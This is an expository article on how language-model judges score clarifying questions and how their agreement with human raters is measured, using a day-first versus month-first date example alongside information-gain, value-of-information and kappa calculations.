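# Language-model judges of clarifying questions and their agreement with human raters

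## Clarifying questions and language-model judges

A clarifying question is one that a system asks its user before acting, to get information that the request left out or left ambiguous. Search engines, chatbots and coding assistants all receive requests that call for one. Developers who want their systems to ask better questions need a way to score those questions, and since 2023 many have used a second language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. This model, which researchers call a judge, is instructed to score the questions or compare them.

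Language-model judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, but their scores are useful only to the extent that they reflect what makes a question helpful. A question can be long, detailed and polite without eliciting the one fact the system lacks.

### Ambiguous requests and the questions they call for

A request is ambiguous when the correct response depends on something the user has not made clear. Zhang and Choi (2025) formalize this in *Clarify When Necessary*. A request *x* has several feasible responses, one of which, *y\**, matches what the user meant. A clarifying question *q* has several possible answers, which Zhang and Choi assume, for simplicity, correspond one to one with the feasible responses. The user's actual answer, *a\**, therefore identifies *y\**. Their example is "Who won the US Open?" A system that responds immediately might name Novak Djokovic, but if it first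 asks which event the user means and learns it is the women's singles, it can name Coco Gauff.

Clarifying questions can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Zhang and Choi tested GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model) on a set of factual questions, with every interpretation weighted equally, and found that its accuracy rose from 22.7 to 40.8 percent when it was given a clarifying question and its answer. A second model wrote those clarifying questions with access to all the interpretations, so the result indicates how much well-aimed questions can help, not how much the questions that systems ask unaided would help.

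Deciding whether to ask a clarifying question is separate from evaluating how good the question is, which happens after the system has asked it. As Zhang and Choi point out, "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it seldom does, and a system that stopped to check would waste the user's time.

A user asks a system to convert a column of dates to the form YYYY-MM-DD. One entry is 03/04/2025. The correct output is 2025-04-03 if the day comes first, as in Britain, and 2025-03-04 if the month comes first, as in the United States. No other entry shows which order the column uses (25/04/2025 would, since there is no twenty-fifth month). The order of day and month is therefore the *target ambiguity*, the missing or ambiguous detail whose value changes the correct response. Three systems each reply with a question.

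- **Question A:** "Are these day-first or month-first?"
- **Question B** thanks the user and then asks, at some length, whether the new column should have the name date_iso, sit to the right of the old one and leave the old one in place as a backup.
- **Question C:** "Could you give more details?"

Question A is *on target*, meaning that its plausible answers would settle the target ambiguity. Question B is on topic, specific and polite, and it raises points the request left open, but the user's reply would tell the system nothing more about the dates. Mistakes on the points B raises are also easier to fix. A user can rename a column in seconds, whereas a wrong guess about the date order turns 3 April into 4 March with nothing in the output to reveal the error. Question C is generic, so the user might mention the date format in reply or might instead explain what the spreadsheet is for. One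 formal measure of the difference between A and the others is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's intent once the user has answered.

### Why researchers use a judge

Before language-model judges came into use, researchers relied mainly on human raters and on automatic counts of shared words. The human ratings in *Ask what's missing and what's useful* (2021) are typical of the period. Three crowd workers rated each machine-written question on yes-or-no items, such as whether it was relevant to its context and whether it was in fluent English. To measure usefulness, the researchers showed workers two questions in random order and asked which was more useful. The method is sound, but it has to be repeated for every new system and version. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation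 "exceptionally slow and costly", and Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *AGENT-CQ*, add that human judgements of clarifying questions can also be subjective.

Measuring word overlap takes almost no computation. The evaluator counts how many words or short phrases the system's question shares with a reference question written by a person. The usual measures are BLEU, which counts how many of the phrases in the system's question appear in the reference, and ROUGE, which counts how many of the phrases in the reference appear in the system's question. *Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2023) used both, alongside human ratings of fluency, relevance, clarification and usefulness.

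A good question can be worded in many ways, so word overlap with a reference question is an unreliable measure of quality. If Question A is the reference, "Is 03/04/2025 the third of April or the fourth of March?" would serve the user just as well but shares only the word "or" with it. The statement "These are day-first or month-first" contains every word of A but is not a question.

Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, showed that both kinds of error occur in practice. They had people write new questions for existing datasets under the original instructions, then scored the new questions against the old ones. On 748 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the new human questions had a BLEU score of 12.78 out of 100, while a small fine-tuned model scored 19.53. On 96 examples from a second dataset, sentences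 that reused the reference's vocabulary but were not questions averaged 0.40 on a version of ROUGE, against 0.34 for the valid human questions. Overlap did catch the crudest failures, since questions drawn at random scored 0.10. The study's task was to write a question for a given passage and answer, so the results apply to clarifying questions by analogy, but the analogy seems close because there are usually at least as many ways to ask about an ambiguity as to word a comprehension question.

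A language-model judge can assess a clarifying question without a reference wording to compare it with. Zheng and colleagues gave this practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and the evidence that made it credible. When they compared verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time on opening turns, while the experts agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. But a judge that can recognise a good answer may not recognise a good clarifying question, because the question's value depends on information the user has not yet given.

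### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with instructions, the user's request, the text to score, and sometimes a few worked examples. It gives its verdict as a yes or no, a number, or the letter of the better candidate, in a fixed format that a program can read. In their published prompts, Zheng and colleagues also ask for a short explanation before the verdict.

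In *rubric scoring*, the judge rates one question at a time against written criteria. Siro and colleagues, for example, use a ten-point scale for each of seven aspects.

In *pairwise judging*, the judge receives two candidates for the same request and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. In *CLAIM* (2026), GPT-5 receives a user's query and two anonymised outputs and returns win, tie or lose.

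The wording of the criteria matters under either method. The general-purpose prompts of Zheng and colleagues list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, which are reasonable criteria for an answer. In the date example, a judge that faithfully applied "level of detail" would favour Question B over Question A on that criterion.

Whether the judge is given the missing detail matters just as much. If it receives only the request and the question, it has to identify the target ambiguity itself, which in the date example means recognizing that 03/04/2025 has two readings. Some evaluators supply an *answer key*, a record of the missing detail, which they have because they removed that detail from the request themselves or had someone annotate it. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote programming problems so that a requirement became ambiguous, inconsistent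 or incomplete, and gave their judge both the rewritten problem and the original, which lets a judge compare the question with the detail that changed.

A model called a "judge" sometimes does jobs other than scoring clarifying questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), one judge model first determines whether a message is a clarification request or a final answer. It also grades the final answers and plays the user, revealing only the information that the system explicitly asks for. In this last role, the model is a simulated user, and how well it answers is separate from how well a judge scores.

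### Three judgements under one name

Papers that report clarification quality may be measuring whether the system asked a question at all, whether the question was on target, or how good it was overall. The date example shows how these measures differ.

| Reply | Did the system ask? | Was the question on target? | How good was it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts every date as month-first | No | – | – |
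| Question A | Yes | Yes | Good: short and easy to answer |
| Question B | Yes | No | Depends on how much the criteria reward detail and courtesy |
| Question C | Yes | No | Poor: generic |

Judging whether a system asked for clarification requires only a yes or a no. *AM-Bench* (2026), which studies AI agents working on underspecified tasks, marks a run as positive if it contains at least one explicit request to the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission needed for the task. Private reasoning, rhetorical questions and optional follow-ups unrelated to the task do not count. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make a similar decision about replies to ambiguous questions about images. Their judge receives the user's question, the reply and four worked examples. On 100 replies, it agreed with each of two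 human annotators 90 to 91 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 97 percent of the time.

Even here the boundary is not always clear. The prompt used by Riedler and colleagues excludes questions that offer to perform a different or additional task. Question B's offer to keep a backup comes close to that, but its question about the column's name does not. Under the *AM-Bench* criteria, B would probably count because the new column is part of the job. A high rate of asking can therefore include many questions like B and nearly every question like C.

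To decide whether a question was on target, the judge has to relate it to a particular gap in the request. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses GPT-5 to do this for software issues, the written bug reports and feature requests that programmers work from. GPT-5 receives an underspecified issue along with the full original and classifies each question. A question is answerable if it requests information that only the full version contains, redundant if the short version already contains that information, and unanswerable if neither does. If the full version of the date request specified day-first dates but not column names, Question A would be answerable and Question B unanswerable. Question C is harder to classify, because the full version does contain "more details" and a lenient judge might pass it for that reason.

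In the human validation of *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in the specifications of research ideas, raters judge separately whether a proposed action addresses the annotated defect and whether carrying it out would obtain enough information to resolve the defect. By these criteria, "Is there anything unusual about the dates?" would address the defect but not obtain enough information to resolve it, since a user who has always written the day first would truthfully answer no.

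The third judgement is **how good the question was overall**, which covers clarity, tone, brevity, ease of answering and any other criteria. The comparison in *CLAIM* is of this kind, since its stated purpose is to capture overall usefulness and interaction quality. An overall judgement is legitimate because users care how a system addresses them. But it can favour a question that is off target, and a reader who sees only the overall result cannot tell when that has happened.

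HumanEvalComm, an early benchmark that used GPT-3.5 as its judge, shows the problem with combining the judgements. Wu and Fard report a Communication Rate, the share of first replies that contain no code, and a Good Question Rate, the share of all first replies that the judge labels "Good" for recovering the missing information. Because the second rate divides by all replies, a system that seldom asks questions will score low even if its questions are good. Wu and Fard also define "Bad" inconsistently. Their definition covers replies with no question or an irrelevant one, but their prompt reserves the lowest mark for replies with no question and gives the middle mark to questions that cannot help recover the requirement. Question B would be "Bad" by the definition and "Fair" by the prompt.

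Wu and Fard found that the judge sometimes wrongly gave a middle or top mark to replies that contained only code and explanation, with no question. The open models sometimes replied this way, which Wu and Fard give as one reason those models scored well above ChatGPT on the Good Question Rate. A separate yes-or-no check for whether the reply asked a question, made before scoring its quality, would have removed many of these errors.

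Later designs tend to score each quality separately. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025), the judge sees the whole dialogue and the fully specified request, and gives separate marks for qualities including detecting the ambiguity, covering every missing detail, relevance and clarity. Over 200 synthetic dialogues about supply chains, the system under test averaged 4.48 out of 5 for relevance but 4.15 for coverage, and the dialogues that failed outright often had low coverage marks. A single quality score would have hidden that pattern. The marks need some caution because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the questions, answered them and judged them. Zhao and colleagues compared only the coverage marks with human ratings, on 50 dialogues that one of them had scored.

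## What makes a clarifying question hit the real ambiguity

An evaluator can check whether a question is on target by listing the readings the request allows, imagining the replies a user might sensibly give, and seeing whether every reply would leave only one reading. "Are the dates day-first?" passes when there are two readings, because either a yes or a no leaves one. If a user asks who won the US Open, "Do you mean the women's singles?" works only if the answer is yes, because a no still leaves the men's singles and the doubles.

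*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a strict version of this test for problems that are missing one fact. Each problem consists of variables, the constraints that connect them, and one target variable to solve for. A right question asks for a value that is not given, cannot be derived from the problem, and is sufficient to compute the target. In one example, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the problem is to find how many remain. The right question is how many she started with, since the problem already gives the number she ate.

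Janet's problem has no answer until someone supplies the missing number. Li and colleagues call this underspecification and distinguish it from semantic ambiguity, where a request has several readings and each yields an answer. The date request is semantically ambiguous because a program can convert the column either way without an error. No one can prove by calculation which readings deserve attention, and Li and colleagues note that semantic ambiguity can vary between individuals or populations.

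### Qualities that are easily confused with being on target

A question can have any of the qualities below and miss the date order, or lack the quality and still settle it.

| Quality | Has the quality but is off target | Is on target but lacks the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | "Should the new date column sit beside the old one?" | "Was the computer that produced this file set up for Britain or the United States?" |
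| Specificity | "Should the new column be exactly 12 characters wide?" | "What date format does the file use?" |
| Clarity of wording | "Do you want to keep the old column?" | "Day is first or the month which in these?" |
| Answerability | "Could you give more details?" | "Which locale setting did the export program apply?" |
| Usefulness | "May I overwrite your only copy of the file?" | "Are these day-first or month-first?", when the user only wants to count entries per year |

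The question about the computer doesn't mention dates, but the reply gives their order unless the set-up was unusual. A judge that checked whether the question and the ambiguity had the same subject would give the question a lower score.

Specificity concerns how much a question covers. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) has a rubric for questions to clinicians about gaps in their notes, which scores specificity separately from how important or answerable the missing fact is. The top mark goes to a question about one exact attribute with a single correct answer, such as the left knee's range of motion in degrees. Long wording does not lower the mark. The question about column width would score very well on this scale. The question about date format would score lower because it covers separators and digits as well as order, but the reply "DD/MM/YYYY"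 would still settle the order.

A question can also be so specific that it stops being informative. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) imagine a forum user who wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu the user has is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is just as specific, but the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the user is running one exact combination of version, kernel and processor type is too specific, because the helper learns very little if the answer is no.

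A question is answerable here if the user can supply the answer. *Asking What Matters* describes a tension between answerability and the other qualities: anyone can respond to a request for more details, but the response gives limited guidance, while a question about the internal state of a cache manager may ask for useful information that a typical user does not have.

Usefulness is the broadest of the five because it depends on what the system does with the answer and how much worse off the user would have been without it.

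### How much uncertainty an answer removes

Information gain puts a number on how far a question narrows the possibilities. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses it to choose which of several ambiguities in a database request to clarify first. For an unclear detail *X* and a set of possible correct responses *Y*, the gain is

*I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)*, where *H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)*.

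*H(Y)* is the uncertainty before the question, and *H(Y | X)* is the average uncertainty left after the user clarifies the detail. Both are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

If day-first and month-first are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. Question A removes all of it, so its gain is 1 bit. Question B, about the new column's name, position and backup, leaves the two orders equally likely, so its gain is 0. Question C, the request for more details, has an expected gain of half a bit if half of all users would mention the date order in reply, whichever order they use.

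If nine in ten such users write the day first, the starting uncertainty falls to −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and question A can remove no more than that. The question still addresses the real ambiguity, but the system could guess the answer correctly nine times in ten without asking.

An evaluator who knows what the user meant can calculate the gain for that one user. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do this to train a model to ask better questions. They divide the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer with the user's reply by the probability without it, and take the logarithm. Without the limits they put on the score, a reply of "day first" under the 90/10 prior would earn log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and "month first" would earn log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The same question therefore scores low with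 one user and high with another, though the average, weighted by how often each reply comes, is again 0.47 bits.

When there are more than two readings, a question can narrow them down without settling which one the user meant. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, show that if all the candidate solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them into two equal halves. Suppose the US Open question had eight equally likely readings, four in tennis and four in golf, which amounts to 3 bits of uncertainty. "Tennis or golf?" removes 1 bit. "Is it the women's singles?" removes only about 0.54 bits, because the answer is usually no, which leaves seven readings. A question that lists all eight would remove all 3 bits, but the user would have to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with few options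 and an even split.

Question B scored 0 only because the calculation measured uncertainty about the date order. B asks about three other details, and if each is independent and has two equally likely answers, B's answer removes 3 bits of uncertainty about what the user wants, while A's removes 1. An evaluator who measured uncertainty about everything the user wants would rank B first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object more generally that information gain ignores how well the task goes afterwards, so it can favour questions irrelevant to the task.

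### What the answer is worth

The remedy is to value an answer by the improvement it allows in the final response. Rao and Daumé gave an early formal statement of this for clarifying questions, using an idea from decision theory, the expected value of perfect information. For a post *p* and a candidate question *qᵢ*, the value is

*EVPI(qᵢ | p) = Σⱼ P(aⱼ | p, qᵢ) × U(p + aⱼ)*.

The sum takes the usefulness *U* of adding each possible answer *aⱼ* to the post and weights it by the probability that the user would give that answer. Among the Ubuntu questions, the wifi question fails because no answer would be very useful, and the over-specific one fails because its only informative answer, "yes", is unlikely.

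In Rao and Daumé's model, *U* measures how much more complete the post becomes, which is not quite the same as how much better the eventual help is. They trained the model on about 62,000 posts from three technical forums. They labelled each post's own question and answer as useful and those from similar posts as not useful, and they acknowledge that these labels are noisy. The model therefore learned something close to what forum regulars tend to ask.

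Rao and Daumé's value-of-information formula has lasted better than their implementation of it. On 500 test posts, the model chose from ten candidate questions, and 27.7 percent of the time its first choice was one that at least one of two experts had picked as best. The rate was 17.5 percent for random choice and 25.2 percent for a neural network with the same inputs but without the value-of-information structure. When Rao and Daumé removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant.

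Rao and Daumé's sum can rank questions about the same post, but it cannot show whether even the best one is worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, subtract what the system could achieve by acting at once:

*VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(after answer y) − V(now)*.

*V* is the expected utility of the best action given what the system believes at that point. A penalty for the user's effort is then subtracted. The experiments include a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10, so removing the same amount of uncertainty is worth more in the medical case.

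The date example shows how much an answer's value can diverge from the number of bits it provides. Suppose that repairing a wrong date order takes the user 100 minutes and repairing a wrong column name takes 1 minute. A system that does not ask will choose the more likely option, so its expected loss is the probability of the other option multiplied by the repair time. An answer that settles the matter prevents that loss.

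| Detail the question settles | Odds | Information gain | Minutes saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date order | 50/50 | 1 bit | 50 |
| Date order | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 10 |
| Date order | 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 1 |
| Column name | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Even if 99 in 100 users write the day first, asking about the date order saves twice as much time as asking about the name, although it removes less than a tenth as much uncertainty. If a question takes the user half a minute to read and answer, asking about the name saves only as much time as it takes.

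Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users to compare methods that aim to reduce uncertainty with a value-based method on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-reducing methods came close to the value-based method in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The judge model that scored correctness matched human annotators on 41 of 57 checks of answer quality, so small differences in correctness mean little. The difference in the number of questions does not depend on the judge's scores.

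Both calculations need probabilities. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by testing whether a missing fact could change the best plan. In its benchmark, an AI agent plans routes, shifts and similar operations, while a human or simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver considers the case where the fact holds and the case where it doesn't. It picks the plan that does best in its worse case and records the loss in that case as the regret. The regret is zero if the same plan is best in both cases.

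In one task, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, though both sound equally important. In another task, about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about the price doesn't help choose one. A judge that considers only how important a fact sounds would have trouble noticing when it affects the result but not the decision.

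Across 43 tasks, agents using four leading models uncovered only 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the plan and 32 to 41 percent of the matched facts that did not. Regret is also a limited measure because it doesn't account for how likely a fact is. The date order would receive the same score at odds of 99/1 as at 50/50.

### Why competent raters can disagree

A judge that sees only the request and the question has to guess which readings are plausible, how common each one is, and how much a wrong reading would matter given what the user plans to do with the result. People make the same guesses, usually without noticing.

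Two raters can both understand the date problem and disagree about Question A without either being mistaken. Suppose one works with British clients and puts the chance of day-first dates at 99 percent, while the other handles files from many countries and puts it at 50. With the repair times above, Question A saves 1 minute by the first rater's estimate and 50 by the second's, so one may call it pedantic and the other essential. They may also picture different uses for the dates. A wrong order does far more damage in a list of payment deadlines than in a list of old newsletters.

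Researchers also cannot look up how likely each meaning is. Zhang and Choi call annotating the true distribution of what users mean "intractable and temperamental", because the distribution changes with time, place and personal preference. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all solutions compatible with the request as equally likely. This is a reasonable default, but it would give "Boston, Georgia" the same weight as Boston, Massachusetts.

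Researchers also disagree about what kind of ambiguity a request contains. In *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) give the example of a query asking for the real name of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film. One research team classified the query as lacking a specific element. Zhang and Choi classified it as a conflict between the literal and the implied meaning, since the user may want the actress's name or the character's full name.

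These differences affect some judgements less than others. Rao and Daumé's experts agreed much more on which questions were acceptable than on which was best. AGENT-CQ splits the score into seven criteria, which helps where a criterion does not depend on the rater's guess about the user. For example, both raters of Question A could agree that it is clearly worded. An answer key goes further by specifying which detail is missing, but it does not specify how easily the system could have guessed it.

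A judge without an answer key must also work out what information is missing, or it has no sound basis for calling a question on target. On the logic and planning problems in *QuestBench*, the models that Li and colleagues tested, mostly from 2024, chose the right question less than half the time. They often failed even on problems they could solve when given the missing fact. These results, like those of Tang and colleagues on much newer models, concern asking questions, which is a different task from judging them.

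### Hard cases

Suppose the user also asks the system to remove duplicate rows, without saying which of two conflicting rows to keep. Question A settles the date order but not which row to keep. If a question passes only when its answer makes the whole task solvable, no question about just one of these details can pass. Li and colleagues observe that a problem with several missing facts becomes one with a single missing fact once the others are known, which suggests giving A full credit for the ambiguity it addresses. The evaluator then has to record separately how many ambiguities the system's questions covered.

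*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record for coding and database tasks with three to five gaps each. It calculates the share of questions that were relevant and the share of gaps that the questions resolved, then combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. An agent that asks 50 questions, of which 8 percent are relevant, and resolves 80 percent of the gaps scores 14.5 percent.

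The importance of one missing fact can also depend on which other facts the agent knows. In a routing task from Tang and colleagues, the regret for a missing 25-minute limit on each ride is zero if the agent knows only its records, but 0.141, on a scale from 0 to 1, once it knows the other missing facts. For the return time of vehicle 1, regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007. A judge therefore needs to see the conversation so far, because an earlier answer can change whether a question is worth asking.

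A compound question can address the real ambiguity and still leave it unresolved, because users skip parts of long questions. A system might ask what to name the new column, where to put it, whether to keep a backup, whether the dates are day-first or month-first, and whether to bold the header. Only the date question is needed, and a user who answers it supplies the full bit. If half of users skipped it, the expected gain would fall to half a bit, and all users would still have to read four needless questions.

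Scoring rules can hide the burden that a compound question places on the user. Under Trinh and colleagues' formula, five separate questions, only one of them relevant, would have a precision of 20 percent, but the same five bundled into one message would have 100 percent if the judge accepted the bundle as relevant. The clinical rubric avoids this by scoring cognitive load separately and putting compound questions at the top of that scale. For the date example, the most informative verdict would be that the compound question is on target but places a heavy burden on the user.

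In the last case, the user cannot answer the question. If a colleague sent the spreadsheet, the user may reply "I don't know" to Question A, which leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat such replies as random noise for simplicity, but they suggest that other methods could penalise questions likely to draw uncertain answers. If only 30 percent of users in this position know the order, Question A has an expected gain of 0.3 bits at even odds and saves 15 minutes on average instead of 50.

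Calling A on target but marking it down for answerability is clearer, because the two questions need different fixes. B needs to ask about a different subject, while A needs to get at the same information by asking about something the user knows, such as "Which country does your colleague work in?"

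## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

Researchers check a judge by having people label some of the same clarifying questions and comparing the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of questions on which the judge and the human give the same label. Percent agreement can be high even when the judge cannot tell an off-target question from an on-target one.

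Suppose human raters call 90 of 100 questions on target and the judge calls all 100 on target. They agree 90 percent of the time, the same rate a program would reach by labeling every question "on target" without reading it, but the judge has missed all ten off-target questions.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random:

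*κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*.

*Pₒ* is the observed share of matching labels and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, *Pₑ* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as *Pₒ*, so kappa is 0.

Suppose a different judge and the human raters each call 80 of the 100 questions on target. They both call the same 72 questions on target and the same 12 off target, so they agree on 84 percent. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. If the labels were split evenly, the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68.

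| Case | Both say on target | Only the human does | Only the judge does | Neither does | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Each passes 80 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84% | 0.50 |
| Each passes 50 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 84% | 0.68 |

The lower kappa in the second row reflects a real weakness in that judge, which catches only 12 of the 20 off-target questions (60 percent), while the judge in the third row catches 42 of 50 (84 percent). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a judge as reliable if its kappa exceeds 0.6 and its agreement exceeds 80 percent. By that rule of thumb, the third judge is reliable and the second is not.

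Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found the same gap between the two kinds of statistic in *Judging the Judges*, which tested eleven language models and two word-matching rules as judges of trivia answers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with people well over 80 percent of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Even judges with more than 90 percent agreement sometimes gave a system an overall mark more than 10 points away from the human mark.

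Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. If two raters both pass 96 questions and each rejects a different two of the remaining four, they agree 96 percent of the time but their kappa is −0.02. For this reason *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when labels are lopsided. AC1 would be 0.96 for those two raters, which seems fair, but it would also be 0.89 for the judge that passes everything. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate any of these statistics.

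### Scores on a scale

When raters give marks from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. The quadratically weighted form penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

*weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)*.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the questions rather than from the raters. The absolute-agreement version counts a rater's general harshness or generosity as disagreement, while the consistency version ignores it. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks.

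These statistics can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose human raters score 100 questions from 1 to 5, with 20 questions at each score, and the judge scores each question one point higher, except that a 5 stays a 5.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.80 |
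| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.97 |

Correlation doesn't detect whether a judge is uniformly more generous than human raters, because it measures each score from that rater's own average. Adding a point to every score raises the average by a point and leaves the distances from it unchanged. The correlations here are below 1 only because the scale stops at 5. But the generosity matters if a developer keeps every question scored 4 or above, because the developer would keep 60 questions using the judge's scores and 40 using the human raters'.

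Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge scores more harshly than human raters. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 managers scored business advice from 1 to 5. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, although the judge gave 3.53 on average and the managers 4.58. Only 57.5 percent of the judge's scores fell within one point of the managers' average.

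Weighted kappa penalises a judge's generosity only lightly when its marks are close to the human ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge gave the same mark as the human consensus on 66.7 percent of items on a five-level scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. Weighted kappa between pairs of human experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. It is a better summary than exact agreement if the scores are averaged, but a high value is less reassuring if a single point decides whether a question passes.

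All correlations also depend on how much the questions differ in quality. If nearly all of them are good, small differences of opinion can substantially change the ranking. Ozturk Birim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 for how well the advice was justified but only 0.530 for how actionable it was, where both the judge and the managers gave nearly everything high marks. Each correlation is based on only ten pieces of advice.

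### Individual questions and whole systems

A judge can rank systems correctly while often being wrong about individual questions. Suppose human raters label 70, 50 and 30 percent of the questions from three systems as on target, and the judge gives the wrong label 30 percent of the time, at random. On average, the judge labels 58, 50 and 42 percent as on target. The system-level correlation is 1, but agreement on individual questions is 70 percent and kappa is 0.40. The judge also shrinks the gap between the best and worst systems from 40 points to 16.

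Thakur and colleagues found that judges can rank systems much as humans do even when they agree less well with humans on individual answers. Mistral 7B, a small model, had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, and a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer had 0.64. Yet their rankings of nine systems had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's.

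The judge's errors cancel only if they fall evenly across the systems. If one system writes longer questions and the judge is too lenient towards long questions, the ranking can be wrong even when agreement on individual questions is high. Matching the human ranking of a few systems is also weak evidence of agreement, since a random ordering of three systems matches one time in six. These cautions apply to system rankings like the one in AGENT-CQ.

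System-level agreement may be enough for choosing which of several systems to release. But a developer who uses the judge to pick the question a user will see, or to filter training examples, needs agreement on individual questions.

### How far people agree about clarifying questions

A low score for a judge may reflect disagreement among the people it is compared with. Rao and Daumé measured such disagreement among ten experts in Unix-based systems, grouped into five pairs. Both members of a pair read the same 100 forum posts. For each post, they chose the best of ten candidate questions and marked any others they considered acceptable.

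The experts' kappa was only 0.15 when they chose the best question. If their choices were spread evenly over the ten candidates, this kappa would mean that they chose the same question for about 24 posts in 100, compared with 10 by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for which questions were acceptable, and it rose to 0.87 when Rao and Daumé required only that one expert's best question be acceptable to the other.

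For about 85 percent of posts, both experts in the pair accepted more than two of the candidate questions. A judge that disagrees with an expert's first choice may therefore have chosen another good question, and counting only exact matches would then underrate the judge.

Agreement also varies by criterion. In *Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* (2021), agreement between raters of product questions, measured by Randolph's kappa, was 0.93 for grammar, 0.85 for relevance, 0.70 for whether the question sought new information, 0.66 for logic and 0.55 for specificity. Some of the disagreement about new information may come from oversights. For example, a rater who misses the words "blue grey" in a chair's description may think a question about its colour seeks new information.

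Those values are not comparable with Rao and Daumé's. Randolph's kappa assumes that raters who guess use every label equally often, so it would give 0.80 to the judge that passes everything. The figures for grammar and relevance could be high partly because few questions failed on those criteria.

People often word clarifying questions differently even when they want the same information. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), two annotators wrote identical questions 39.3 percent of the time. Their questions differed mainly in how specific they were. For example, one annotator offered "young in series 2" as an option, while the other wrote out the character's name and the film's title.

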